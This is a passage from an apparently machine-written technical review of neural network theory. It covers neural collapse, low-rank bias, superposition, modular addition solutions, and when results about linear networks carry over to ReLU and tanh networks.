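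A sharper prediction concerns which categories a network can learn at all. Suppose a category has K_o items and K_f typical features, hidden among N_o items and N_f features. Each typical feature appears with probability p inside the category, and all other entries are 1 with probability q. The network finds the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

is greater than 1. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features then scores 1.26, so the network can learn it, while one with 30 of each scores 0.71 and disappears in the noise. Simulations of linear networks matched this prediction.

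### Why the examples of a class end up in one place

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho trained image classifiers beyond the point where they fitted all their training examples, and found a pattern in the last hidden layer that they called neural collapse. The representations of examples from each class converged towards a single point. These class points also moved towards equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them, and the output weights for each class lined up with its point. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class points is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten.

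Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a model with only two matrices. They assume that the earlier layers can produce any values, so they treat the last hidden layer as a matrix H of free parameters, with one column per training example. The class scores are W H, where W holds the output weights. This is a two-layer linear network in which each example has its own input unit.

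With weight decay on both matrices, the shrinking is easy to show. For any fixed W, each column of H can be optimized separately to fit its label with as short a vector as possible. Two examples with the same label give the same problem, and the penalty on length ensures that it has only one solution, so their columns must be equal.

For the even spread, suppose the K class points have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, which cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). The collapsed arrangement reaches this limit, so no equally spaced arrangement puts the classes farther apart. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) uses this fact in a proof, and also finds that if weight decay is too strong, the best solution sets everything to zero. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with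 Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proves that with weight decay and the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, collapsed arrangements are the only global minima. Every other point with zero gradient is a saddle with a direction of downward curvature.

ReLU features cannot be negative, so no two class points can be more than 90 degrees apart. According to *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024), the best arrangement under this restriction puts them at right angles. Subtracting the average of the class points restores the even spread. For example, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form an equilateral triangle around their centre.

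The model can also produce collapse without weight decay. Nam and colleagues argue informally from the conservation law that if the weights start small, H and W stay balanced, so H can have no more independent directions than there are classes.

The model contains no real inputs, so it makes the same prediction whether the labels are meaningful or random. It explains how a flexible network arranges its training examples, but not why the network classifies new examples correctly.

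### Deeper models prefer fewer directions

Researchers also observed collapse in layers before the last one, so theorists added more matrices to the model. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, studied L weight matrices on top of free features, with a ReLU after every matrix except the last, squared error and weight decay. Collapse is optimal in this model when there are only two classes or two matrices. But they proved that another arrangement has a lower loss when L is 3 with at least 10 classes, or when L is at least 4 with at least 6 classes.

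Weight decay causes this because, as with the extra linear layers that Parkinson and colleagues studied, the penalty on a product of many matrices comes close to counting the product's nonzero singular values. For K classes, collapse needs K directions in every layer. With ten classes, that means ten directions, but the better arrangement needs only five. It assigns each class a different pair of the five directions, and there are exactly ten such pairs.

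The last ReLU then makes up for the low rank. Each unit in that layer also corresponds to a pair of directions, with a weight of −1 on those two and +1 on the other three. Apart from an overall scale, its input is −2 for the class with the same pair, 0 for classes that share one direction with it, and 2 for the three classes that share none. The ten-by-ten table of these inputs has rank 5. The ReLU replaces −2 with 0, which raises the rank to 10, so the final matrix can fit all ten labels.

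Gradient descent often finds solutions like this. Súkeník and colleagues attached four fully connected layers to a ResNet20 image classifier and trained it on CIFAR-10, with weight decay only on the added layers and their input. The intermediate layers had rank 5 or 6 rather than 10. When they used ordinary weight decay and added five layers, the third added layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on handwritten digits, although the weight decay had to be strong.

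Each class still shrank to a point in all these experiments, and Súkeník and colleagues proved that this remains optimal in the last hidden layer. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* why this shrinking also produces low rank by itself. Once training with weight decay stops changing the weights, each weight matrix is a multiple of its own gradient, and each training example contributes a rank-1 matrix to that gradient. If all examples of a class have the same features and label, they contribute the same matrix, so the later layers have rank at most K, the number of classes.

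Whether collapse is optimal depends more on the number of layers than on the activation function. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) removed the ReLUs, used the cross-entropy loss, and still found that collapse is not optimal for 6 or more classes with two weight matrices, or for 4 or more classes with at least three. One better solution puts the classes in opposite pairs. An example of class 1 gets the scores (1, −1, 0, 0, ...) and one of class 2 gets (−1, 1, 0, 0, ...), so the correct class always has the highest score. With ten classes, this table of scores has rank 5, compared with rank 9 under collapse. In very deep linear models, the best solution has at most two non-negligible singular values, because points around a circle are enough to give the correct class the highest score.

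Trained networks still often collapse, and Garrod and Keating offer a partly heuristic explanation. When weight decay is weak, the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction at some collapsed solutions, so gradient descent can settle there even though better solutions exist. Widening the layers also favours collapse, because the set of weights that produce collapse gains dimensions faster than the set that produces a lower-rank solution, by a ratio that approaches 9/5 for ten classes and rank 5. In their simulations, collapse became more common with wider layers and weaker weight decay.

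Low rank can also arise without weight decay. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, trained the deep linear model without any penalty and found that its singular values push each other apart early in training, which leads to low-rank solutions. Greater width again had the opposite effect.

The effect of depth on collapse also depends on the architecture. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the best solutions for these networks come closer to collapse as depth grows, the reverse of the result for plain stacks of layers. Both have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

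### More features than units

A linear network with five hidden units can keep only five independent directions of its input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how adding a ReLU to the output changes this. The inputs are lists of features, each of which is zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input x to a shorter list h = W x and is trained to reconstruct x from h. The linear version outputs W^T h + b, and the ReLU version outputs max(0, W^T h + b). Some features count more than others in the loss.

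With 20 features and 5 hidden units, the linear model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when the features were usually active. As they became sparser (more often zero), it stored more of them, using directions that were no longer perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. With five features and two hidden units, the ReLU model kept two features when all were always active. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

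The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that h = x_1 − x_2:

| Input | Linear output | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the linear model, each active feature produces a spurious negative value for the other. The ReLU removes these negative values, so the network reconstructs the input perfectly whenever only one feature is active. When both are active, they at least partly cancel, and the network loses information.

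Whether superposition gives a lower error depends on how often both features are active. Suppose the two features are equally important, and each is active with probability p. When both are active, the squared error is twice the square of the smaller feature. This error averages 1/3, so the expected error is p²/3. Storing one feature and always guessing the average for the other gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Superposition is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with superposition and 0.031 with one feature dropped. At p = 1, the errors are 0.33 and 0.08. The best linear model can never do better than dropping one feature, however sparse the features are.

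For more features, Elhage and colleagues adapt a formula from the 2013 work on exact solutions. If W_i is the direction that stores feature i, and all features are equally important, the linear model's loss behaves like

Σ_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

The first sum shrinks as each feature is stored, and the second grows with any overlap between features. In the ReLU model, when only one feature is active, the overlap term becomes max(0, W_i·W_j + b_j)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias also cancels the effect of small positive ones.

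Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks. The mathematics of the toy model is also unfinished. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) studies when such a model can represent every sparse input well. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and distinguishes cases where the model sacrifices some features to store the others from cases where it stores them all.

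### What a single unit means

The hidden layer of a linear network has no preferred directions, because the next layer can undo any reversible mixing of its units. In the trained network from the category example, one unit might measure animal against plant and another canary against salmon. Their values would be (0.66, 0.71) for the canary, (0.66, −0.71) for the salmon and (−0.66, 0) for the two plants. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.97, −0.03) for the canary and (−0.03, 0.97) for the salmon. One unit now looks like a canary detector and the other like a salmon detector, although the network's predictions are the same.

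Rotating the hidden layer preserves the distances between items, so the theory's predictions about categories concern distances, not individual units. Other reversible mixings of the hidden units do not preserve these distances. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weights that solve a given task in a two-layer linear network, and picked a solution in which the items' hidden values formed the outline of an elephant. Solutions with the smallest total squared weights differ from one another only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer, so the data fully determine how similar any two inputs look there. A network that starts from tiny weights ends up close to such a solution.

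Solutions with orderly representations are more robust to noise in the weights, according to Braun and colleagues, because their small hidden values and small output weights magnify such noise less. Test performance and robustness to noise in the inputs do not favour these solutions, since both depend only on the function that the network computes. This matters to neuroscientists, who often compare two brains, or a brain and a network, by their patterns of activity. In simulations with linear networks, how well one network's hidden layer predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two computed the same function.

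ReLU removes most of this freedom, because it acts on each unit separately. Units can always be reordered and rescaled by positive numbers. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that whenever the input and hidden layers have at least two units each, there is a whole region of weights where these are the only freedoms. A ReLU network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs has 220 weights and biases, and the set of functions it can represent has 210 dimensions. For a linear network of that shape, the set has only 100.

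The theorem does not cover every setting of the weights. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed regions with extra freedom even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. Oversized networks have even more freedom because they can contain idle or duplicated units. Braun and colleagues adjusted a trained digit classifier with 1,024 ReLU units until its hidden values for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image, although the exact scores could change.

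A ReLU unit is therefore more meaningful than a linear one, but it need not stand for a single concept. According to Elhage and colleagues, an activation function that acts on each unit separately encourages features to line up with units, while superposition spreads them across several. They consider the hidden units of ordinary transformer layers to have preferred directions. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, have none, so researchers have to search them for meaningful directions instead of inspecting single entries.

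### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is the best-known task for which theorists can write down every weight of a network with nonlinear units. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p, as on a clock with p hours. Each possible value of a and of b has its own input. A linear network fails because its score for each answer is one function of a plus another function of b, so the two cannot interact.

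In 2023, Gromov published an exact solution with one hidden layer of squaring units. Each unit has a frequency k and two phases, α and β. Writing θ for 2πk/p, the unit computes

(cos(θa + α) + cos(θb + β))²,

and its outgoing weight for the answer c is cos(θc + α + β). Multiplying out the square gives several waves, one of which is cos(θ(a + b) + α + β). If the network has many units with evenly spread phases, all the other waves cancel in the output. What remains is proportional to

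cos(θ(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

One frequency is enough in principle, but the margin is tiny. For p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.9985. Summing all 56 frequencies gives the correct answer a score of 56 and every other answer −0.5. Gromov also trained networks of this kind without weight decay, and gradient descent found weights with the same periodic form.

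The same weights also work with ReLU units. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a ReLU unit is the sum of a linear part and an even part. The linear part contains only separate waves in a and b, which cancel over the phases like the others. The even part behaves much like z² and also contains a wave in a + b. Averaged over the phases, the score for c is about 0.135 cos(θ(a + b − c)) for ReLU units and 0.5 cos(θ(a + b − c)) for squaring units, so both networks choose the same answer.

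Sine and cosine waves also appear in trained ReLU networks. Nanda and others (2023) studied a small transformer with a ReLU layer that had learned addition modulo 113. To add a and b, the network represented them by sines and cosines of five main frequencies, combined these into waves in a + b, and scored each possible answer c by summing cos(θ(a + b − c)) over those frequencies θ.

Trained networks can combine the waves differently from Gromov's solution. Zhong and others found two procedures in small transformers in the same year. Some networks multiply the waves for a and b, using attention. Others add them and rely on the ReLU layer, as in the calculation above, but have too few phases to cancel everything else. Their score for the correct answer then varies with |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|, so their predictions are less confident for some pairs of numbers than for others. Gromov's formula describes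 weights that solve the task, but does not determine which procedure a transformer will learn or how many frequencies it will use.

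## When can a result about linear networks be trusted for ReLU networks?

For some datasets, a ReLU network without biases trains exactly like a linear network at half the speed, so results about linear networks apply to it. For others, it trains like several separate linear networks, or like a linear network only at first. In the remaining cases, whether a result carries over depends on which properties of linear networks its proof uses.

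### Exact agreement

The agreement follows from splitting a ReLU unit into its linear and even parts, as in the modular-addition example:

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

A network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases therefore computes

f(x) = (a_1 w_1·x + a_2 w_2·x + ...)/2 + (a_1 |w_1·x| + a_2 |w_2·x| + ...)/2.

The linear part is half the output of the linear network with the same weights. The absolute-value part is an even function, because |w·x| stays the same when x changes sign. In *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) conclude that the only odd functions (those with f(−x) = −f(x)) such a network can compute are linear.

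With a single input number, for example, the network can only compute px + q|x|, however many units it has. It cannot fit the targets −1, −1, 1 and 1 at the points −2, −1, 1 and 2, and its best attempt is the straight line 0.6x. Biases remove this limit, and a second hidden layer relaxes it. The function

max(0, max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2)) − max(0, max(0, −x_1) − max(0, −x_2))

is odd, but it equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at both (0, 1) and (1, 1), so it is not linear.

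The theorem about training assumes symmetric data, meaning that the dataset contains −x as often as x and the target for −x is minus the target for x. Unlimited data with mean-zero Gaussian inputs and a linear target satisfy both conditions.

A ReLU unit learns only from the examples on its active side. If (−x, −y) is as likely as (x, y) in the data, the averages of x_j x_k and y x_j over those examples equal the averages over all the data, because changing the sign of both x and y leaves these products unchanged. Each unit's gradient therefore points in the same direction as a linear unit's but is half as large, because only half the examples contribute to it.

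This argument also requires the even part of the output to stay at zero. Suppose each unit's incoming weights equal its outgoing weight a_i times a shared direction r. The even part is then proportional to |r·x| times the difference between the sum of the squared positive a_i and the sum of the squared negative ones. When training starts from small random weights, early growth lines the units up this way, and in a wide network the two sums are nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues assume the alignment and the equality of the sums hold exactly at the start and prove that they persist.

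Under these assumptions, a ReLU network whose starting weights are √2 times those of a linear network computes at time t exactly what the linear network computes at time t/2. For example, if the task is a single mode of strength 3 and the output starts at 0.001 of the input, the linear network reaches half strength at time 1.33 and the ReLU network at time 2.67. A leaky ReLU network with slope α for negative inputs trains at (1 + α)/2 times the speed of the linear network. The theorem covers squared error and logistic loss, with or without weight decay. In simulations that started from ordinary small random weights, which satisfy the assumptions only roughly, the trained weights differed from the prediction by less than 0.3 per cent.

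The two networks also end up at the same solution, which for squared error is the linear least-squares fit, even if the target is a nonlinear odd function. On symmetric data, this ReLU network can't do better than the best linear fit, so the solution is not a bad local minimum.

Deeper ReLU networks can learn nonlinear functions from symmetric data, so the theorem does not extend to them. When the target is linear, Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the units of each middle layer split into two groups, one active when r·x is positive and the other when it is negative. The weights between the groups were close to zero and those within a group were positive, so the ReLUs after the first layer had no effect. The middle layers had rank 2, compared with rank 1 in a linear network. Zhang and colleagues proved that weights with this structure keep it during training, but only conjectured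 that training from small weights produces it.

### Data that break the symmetry

Linear and ReLU networks can behave differently on as few as two data points. Suppose the target is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. A linear network without a bias converges to x/2, which is off by 1/2 at both points, while a single ReLU unit fits both exactly with max(0, x). In the exclusive-or task with inputs of 1 and −1, opposite inputs have the same target, but a linear network without a bias must give them opposite outputs. It therefore learns nothing from the task, while a ReLU network solves it.

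When data are only slightly asymmetric, a ReLU network can behave like a linear one for a long time before it departs from it. Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network on six labelled points, one of which, at (1, δ), slightly broke the symmetry. The loss first followed that of a linear network and stayed on a plateau while the ReLU network computed a nearly linear function. Eventually the network reached a nonlinear solution. Halving δ roughly doubled the length of the plateau, and with δ = 0 the network never left it. A short experiment on nearly symmetric data could therefore wrongly suggest that a ReLU network can reach only linear solutions.

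Theorists often leave out biases to simplify their proofs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that some published findings about ReLU networks follow from the networks' equivalence to linear ones. Lyu and others proved in 2021 that leaky ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss converge to the linear classifier with the widest margin, provided that a linear classifier can separate the classes and the dataset includes a mirrored copy (−x, −y) of every example. With this symmetry, the networks train like linear ones, which were already known to find this classifier. If the task requires a nonlinear boundary, adding mirrored copies can prevent a network from learning one that it might have found without them.

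*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a ReLU network finds the best fit to a linear target when the inputs are normally distributed. The hidden weights first turn towards the correct direction, then grow, and finally settle. The proof covers finite samples and random starting weights, which the equivalence theorem does not. But with inputs centred on zero and unlimited data the problem is symmetric, so the result shows that ReLU networks can learn linear functions reliably but is little evidence about nonlinear ones.

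### Biases and the start of training

A network with biases never satisfies the symmetry condition, because a bias acts as a weight on a constant input of 1, and the mirrored copy of an example would need −1 in that position. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks like Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024), an early workshop version of the work, suggested adding biases or using asymmetric data to study nonlinear behaviour.

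Experiments in *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) suggest that ReLU networks with biases train much like linear models. On nonlinear tasks, the resemblance lasted only for the early part of training. It also appeared in image classification. The biases made training simpler and strengthened the networks' preference for simple solutions.

The two findings are compatible, because biases let a network compute more functions but can still keep it close to linear at first. In the three-point example of early alignment, the units turned until their biases kept them active at every data point, which would have this effect because a ReLU unit that is always active is linear. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had already proved in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that, for a class of well-behaved inputs, a simple linear model reproduces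 the early training of a network with one hidden layer. That model is also linear in its weights, so the result supports early linearity but not the plateaus of deep linear networks.

Biases can also change which solution training reaches. Suppose a classifier must separate x = −1 from x = 5. The boundary with the widest margin is halfway between them, at 2. If the bias counts as an ordinary weight on a constant input, maximizing the margin in the resulting two-dimensional space gives a weight of 1/2 and a bias of −1/2, which puts the boundary at 1. As Zhang and colleagues point out, adding a constant input is therefore not enough to extend a theorem about networks without biases to networks with them.

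### Several linear networks at once

When a ReLU network learns XOR from small initial weights, each hidden unit ends up pointing towards one of the four data points. A unit that points towards (1, 1) has a negative input at (−1, −1) and an input of zero at the other two points, so it responds only to (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues found that the network's loss curve matched those of four linear networks, each trained on a single point. If the inputs are all perpendicular to one another, two linear networks are enough, one for the examples with positive targets and one for those with negative targets.

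Gated linear networks, the linear networks with switches that Saxe and colleagues introduced in 2022, turn this observation into a general method. The switches can act on units or on connections between layers. A path is a route from input to output through the layers, and it is on only if everything along it is on. Let g_p be 1 when path p is on and 0 otherwise. Gradient flow then depends on the data only through two kinds of averages:

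Σ_yx(p) = average of g_p y x^T, and Σ_xx(j, p) = average of g_j g_p x x^T.

The switches appear nowhere else in the equations, so each path trains like a linear network on the examples for which it is on. Paths that are on for the same examples share the remaining error. If the matrices have matching singular directions and the weights align with them, the modes separate and each follows a scalar equation, as in an ordinary linear network.

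Paths that share weights add an effect that plain linear networks lack. Saxe and colleagues studied a network with seven types of input and seven types of output, joined through one shared hidden layer. The shared weights learn faster because they lie on every path, and their singular values end up √7 (about 2.6) times as large as those of the other layers. The network trained on four output types for each input type, 28 of the 49 combinations, and also handled the remaining 21 correctly.

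### Which switches would a ReLU network choose?

Jarvis and colleagues found small sets of switches that match a ReLU network on a version of exclusive or with a third input. The first two inputs are each 1 or −1, the target y is their exclusive or, also written as 1 or −1, and the third input is Δy. The task requires a nonlinear function when Δ is zero, but the third input alone gives the answer when Δ is positive.

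They compared two sets of switches. The first has two paths, one that is on for the positive examples and one that is on for the negative examples. The first two input coordinates cancel within each class, so the correlation between input and output on each path has strength Δ/2. The second has four paths, each on for one example. Every input has length √(2 + Δ²) and makes up a quarter of the data, so each path's correlation has strength √(2 + Δ²)/4.

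Small initial weights grow faster when the correlation is stronger. At Δ = 0.5, the correlation strength is 0.25 for the two-path network, which learns the linear solution, and 0.375 for the four-path network, which learns the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear solution grows faster. At Δ = 1, the strengths are 0.5 and 0.433, so the linear solution grows faster. The strengths are equal when 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², or Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. In simulations with 128 hidden units, the ReLU network's loss followed that of the faster gated network at each value of Δ tested. ReLU networks can therefore learn a nonlinear boundary even when a linear one would separate the classes.

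Jarvis and colleagues also studied a task in which a network must report an object's properties, some of which depend on which of three contexts is given. The ReLU network behaved like a gated network with one path that was always on and three that were each on in two of the three contexts, rather than one path for each context. This arrangement learned fastest because each path could use more of the data. With four and five contexts, each context-dependent path was on in all but one context. In their proof that only this arrangement matches the ReLU network's loss, they narrow the alternatives to two and then compare those two by simulation.

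The method requires knowing the switches in advance, and the paths are simplest to analyse if the switches stay fixed throughout training. They were fixed from the start in the tasks with one hidden layer, but in the three-point example of early alignment many units change which inputs activate them. Jarvis and colleagues propose a clustering algorithm that finds the groups of units in a ReLU network, and it recovered the correct groups in the three-context task. If the ReLU network must be trained first, however, the theory explains what the network learned but doesn't predict it. Comparing the speeds of candidate switches, as in the exclusive-or example, does give a prediction if the researcher can list the plausible candidates.

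With a second hidden layer, the match was less exact. In the three-context task, the first layer acted linearly and only the second did any switching. The loss dropped at different times across 100 runs because the weights took varying amounts of time to align with the data. The gated network reproduced the typical run and the amount of variation.

### The dispute over method

Theorists disagree about how far to rely on linear models. Nam and colleagues ask researchers to prioritize the layered structure of networks over their activation functions "until its limits are fully explored". A model without activation functions can show whether the layers alone are enough to produce a phenomenon. One of their examples is grokking, which researchers first associated with the complicated structure of algorithmic tasks. They accept that some phenomena may require nonlinear activations, and suggest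 adding the nonlinearity later as a small correction, as physicists do when they start from a solvable system.

Yun and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that "insights obtained from linear networks may not be robust". They base this on the theorem that bad local minima appear for almost any dataset as soon as the activation function has a slight kink. A guarantee proved for linear networks can therefore fail even when the activation is close to linear everywhere.

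Simon and colleagues find linear networks useful but see no single nonlinear model that could take their place. Researchers have solved quadratic networks, networks that learn modular arithmetic and simplified attention layers, among others, and each of these models "captures a slice of fully nonlinear learning dynamics". The models make different assumptions about the data, so their results do not combine into one theory. Simon and colleagues list finding solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights as an open problem.

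The groups disagree partly because they have different types of result in mind. A theorem that no bad minimum exists covers every possible setting of the weights, so a single exception refutes it, while a description of training covers only the settings that training visits. The nearly linear activation from the discussion of bad minima, with slopes of 1.001 and 1, is an example. A network that uses it has bad minima if it has biases, but without biases and on symmetric data it trains like a linear network, about 0.05 per cent faster.

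Reproducing a phenomenon in a linear model shows that layers can cause it, but not that they do so in a ReLU network. For example, linear and quadratic networks both learn in steps, but for different reasons. Sometimes the linear model predicts the opposite of what happens in a nonlinear network, as when the outgoing weights start much larger than the incoming ones. Linear models are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which should then be tested on a network and dataset where the linear and nonlinear predictions differ.

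### Questions to ask about a result

A proof about linear networks does not carry over to ReLU networks if it mixes the hidden units freely, which a ReLU network does not allow. The proof of the rank-one theorem for linear classifiers does this through the matrix conservation law, and Le and Jegelka could extend the theorem only to the linear layers at the end of a ReLU network. Claims about the rank or alignment of whole weight matrices therefore need a separate proof for ReLU layers.

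Results about linear networks that need only homogeneity usually also hold for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, because these activations are homogeneous too. One example is the balance law for single units that Du and colleagues proved, which also holds with biases if each bias counts as an incoming weight. Other proofs, such as those about the fastest escape from zero in deep ReLU networks, rely on multiplying all the network's weights by the same number. In a deep network with biases, this no longer multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number, so these proofs do not apply.

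Results that describe only weights near zero apply to smooth activations with a nonzero slope at zero, but not to ReLU in general. A ReLU network can still behave like a linear one early in training if its data are symmetric or its biases keep the units active. This agreement may end once the weights grow, as it did in the experiments with biases on nonlinear tasks, so a result about the first drop in the loss is more reliable than one about the final solution.

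A ReLU experiment that agrees with a linear theory can be weaker evidence when the data are symmetric or normally distributed. With zero-mean normal inputs and a linear target, for example, the agreement may follow from symmetry alone. A nonlinear target or asymmetric data gives a more informative test.

Whether a result about linear networks can be trusted for ReLU networks depends partly on whether it assumes gradient flow. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that parts of the equivalence between the two kinds of network still hold with large starting weights and moderately large steps. Results that rely on a conserved quantity break more easily, as in the two-weight network trained with large steps.

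### Working through tanh

Tanh gives almost the opposite answers to ReLU:

| Property | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units can mix freely | yes | no | no |
| Homogeneous | yes | yes | no |
| Always nearly linear when weights are small | yes | no | yes |
| Functions of a network with one hidden layer and no biases | linear | linear plus even | odd |

Like ReLU, tanh acts on each unit separately, so the matrix conservation law fails. Tanh is also not homogeneous, so even the balance of a single unit is not exactly constant. The term that changes this balance, zφ'(z) − φ(z) with φ = tanh, is about 500 times larger in magnitude at z = 1 than at z = 0.1. Layers that start balanced therefore stay close to balanced only while the units' inputs are small.

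Results about small weights transfer well to tanh networks because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs. It differs from a straight line by 0.3 per cent at an input of 0.1, by 8 per cent at 0.5 and by 24 per cent at 1. Linear theory therefore reliably predicts the order in which a tanh network starts to learn its modes, but the simulations described earlier showed that its next prediction, that the network moves from saddle to saddle, is unreliable.

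A tanh network can still be nonlinear on symmetric data. Without biases it can compute only odd functions, at any depth, but these include nonlinear ones such as tanh(x_1) + tanh(2x_2). A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases cannot compute that function. But it can solve exclusive or with inputs of 1 and −1, which the tanh network cannot, because exclusive or is an even function of these inputs. An experiment designed to show nonlinear behaviour in one of these networks could therefore fail to show it in the other.

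Gradient flow matters less for the advice to start from orthogonal weights, because that advice depends on how signals pass through the layers at the start of training. The advice held up for tanh networks trained with several optimisers. For predictions about later training, researchers can record the inputs to the hidden units and check how many have left the range where tanh is nearly linear.
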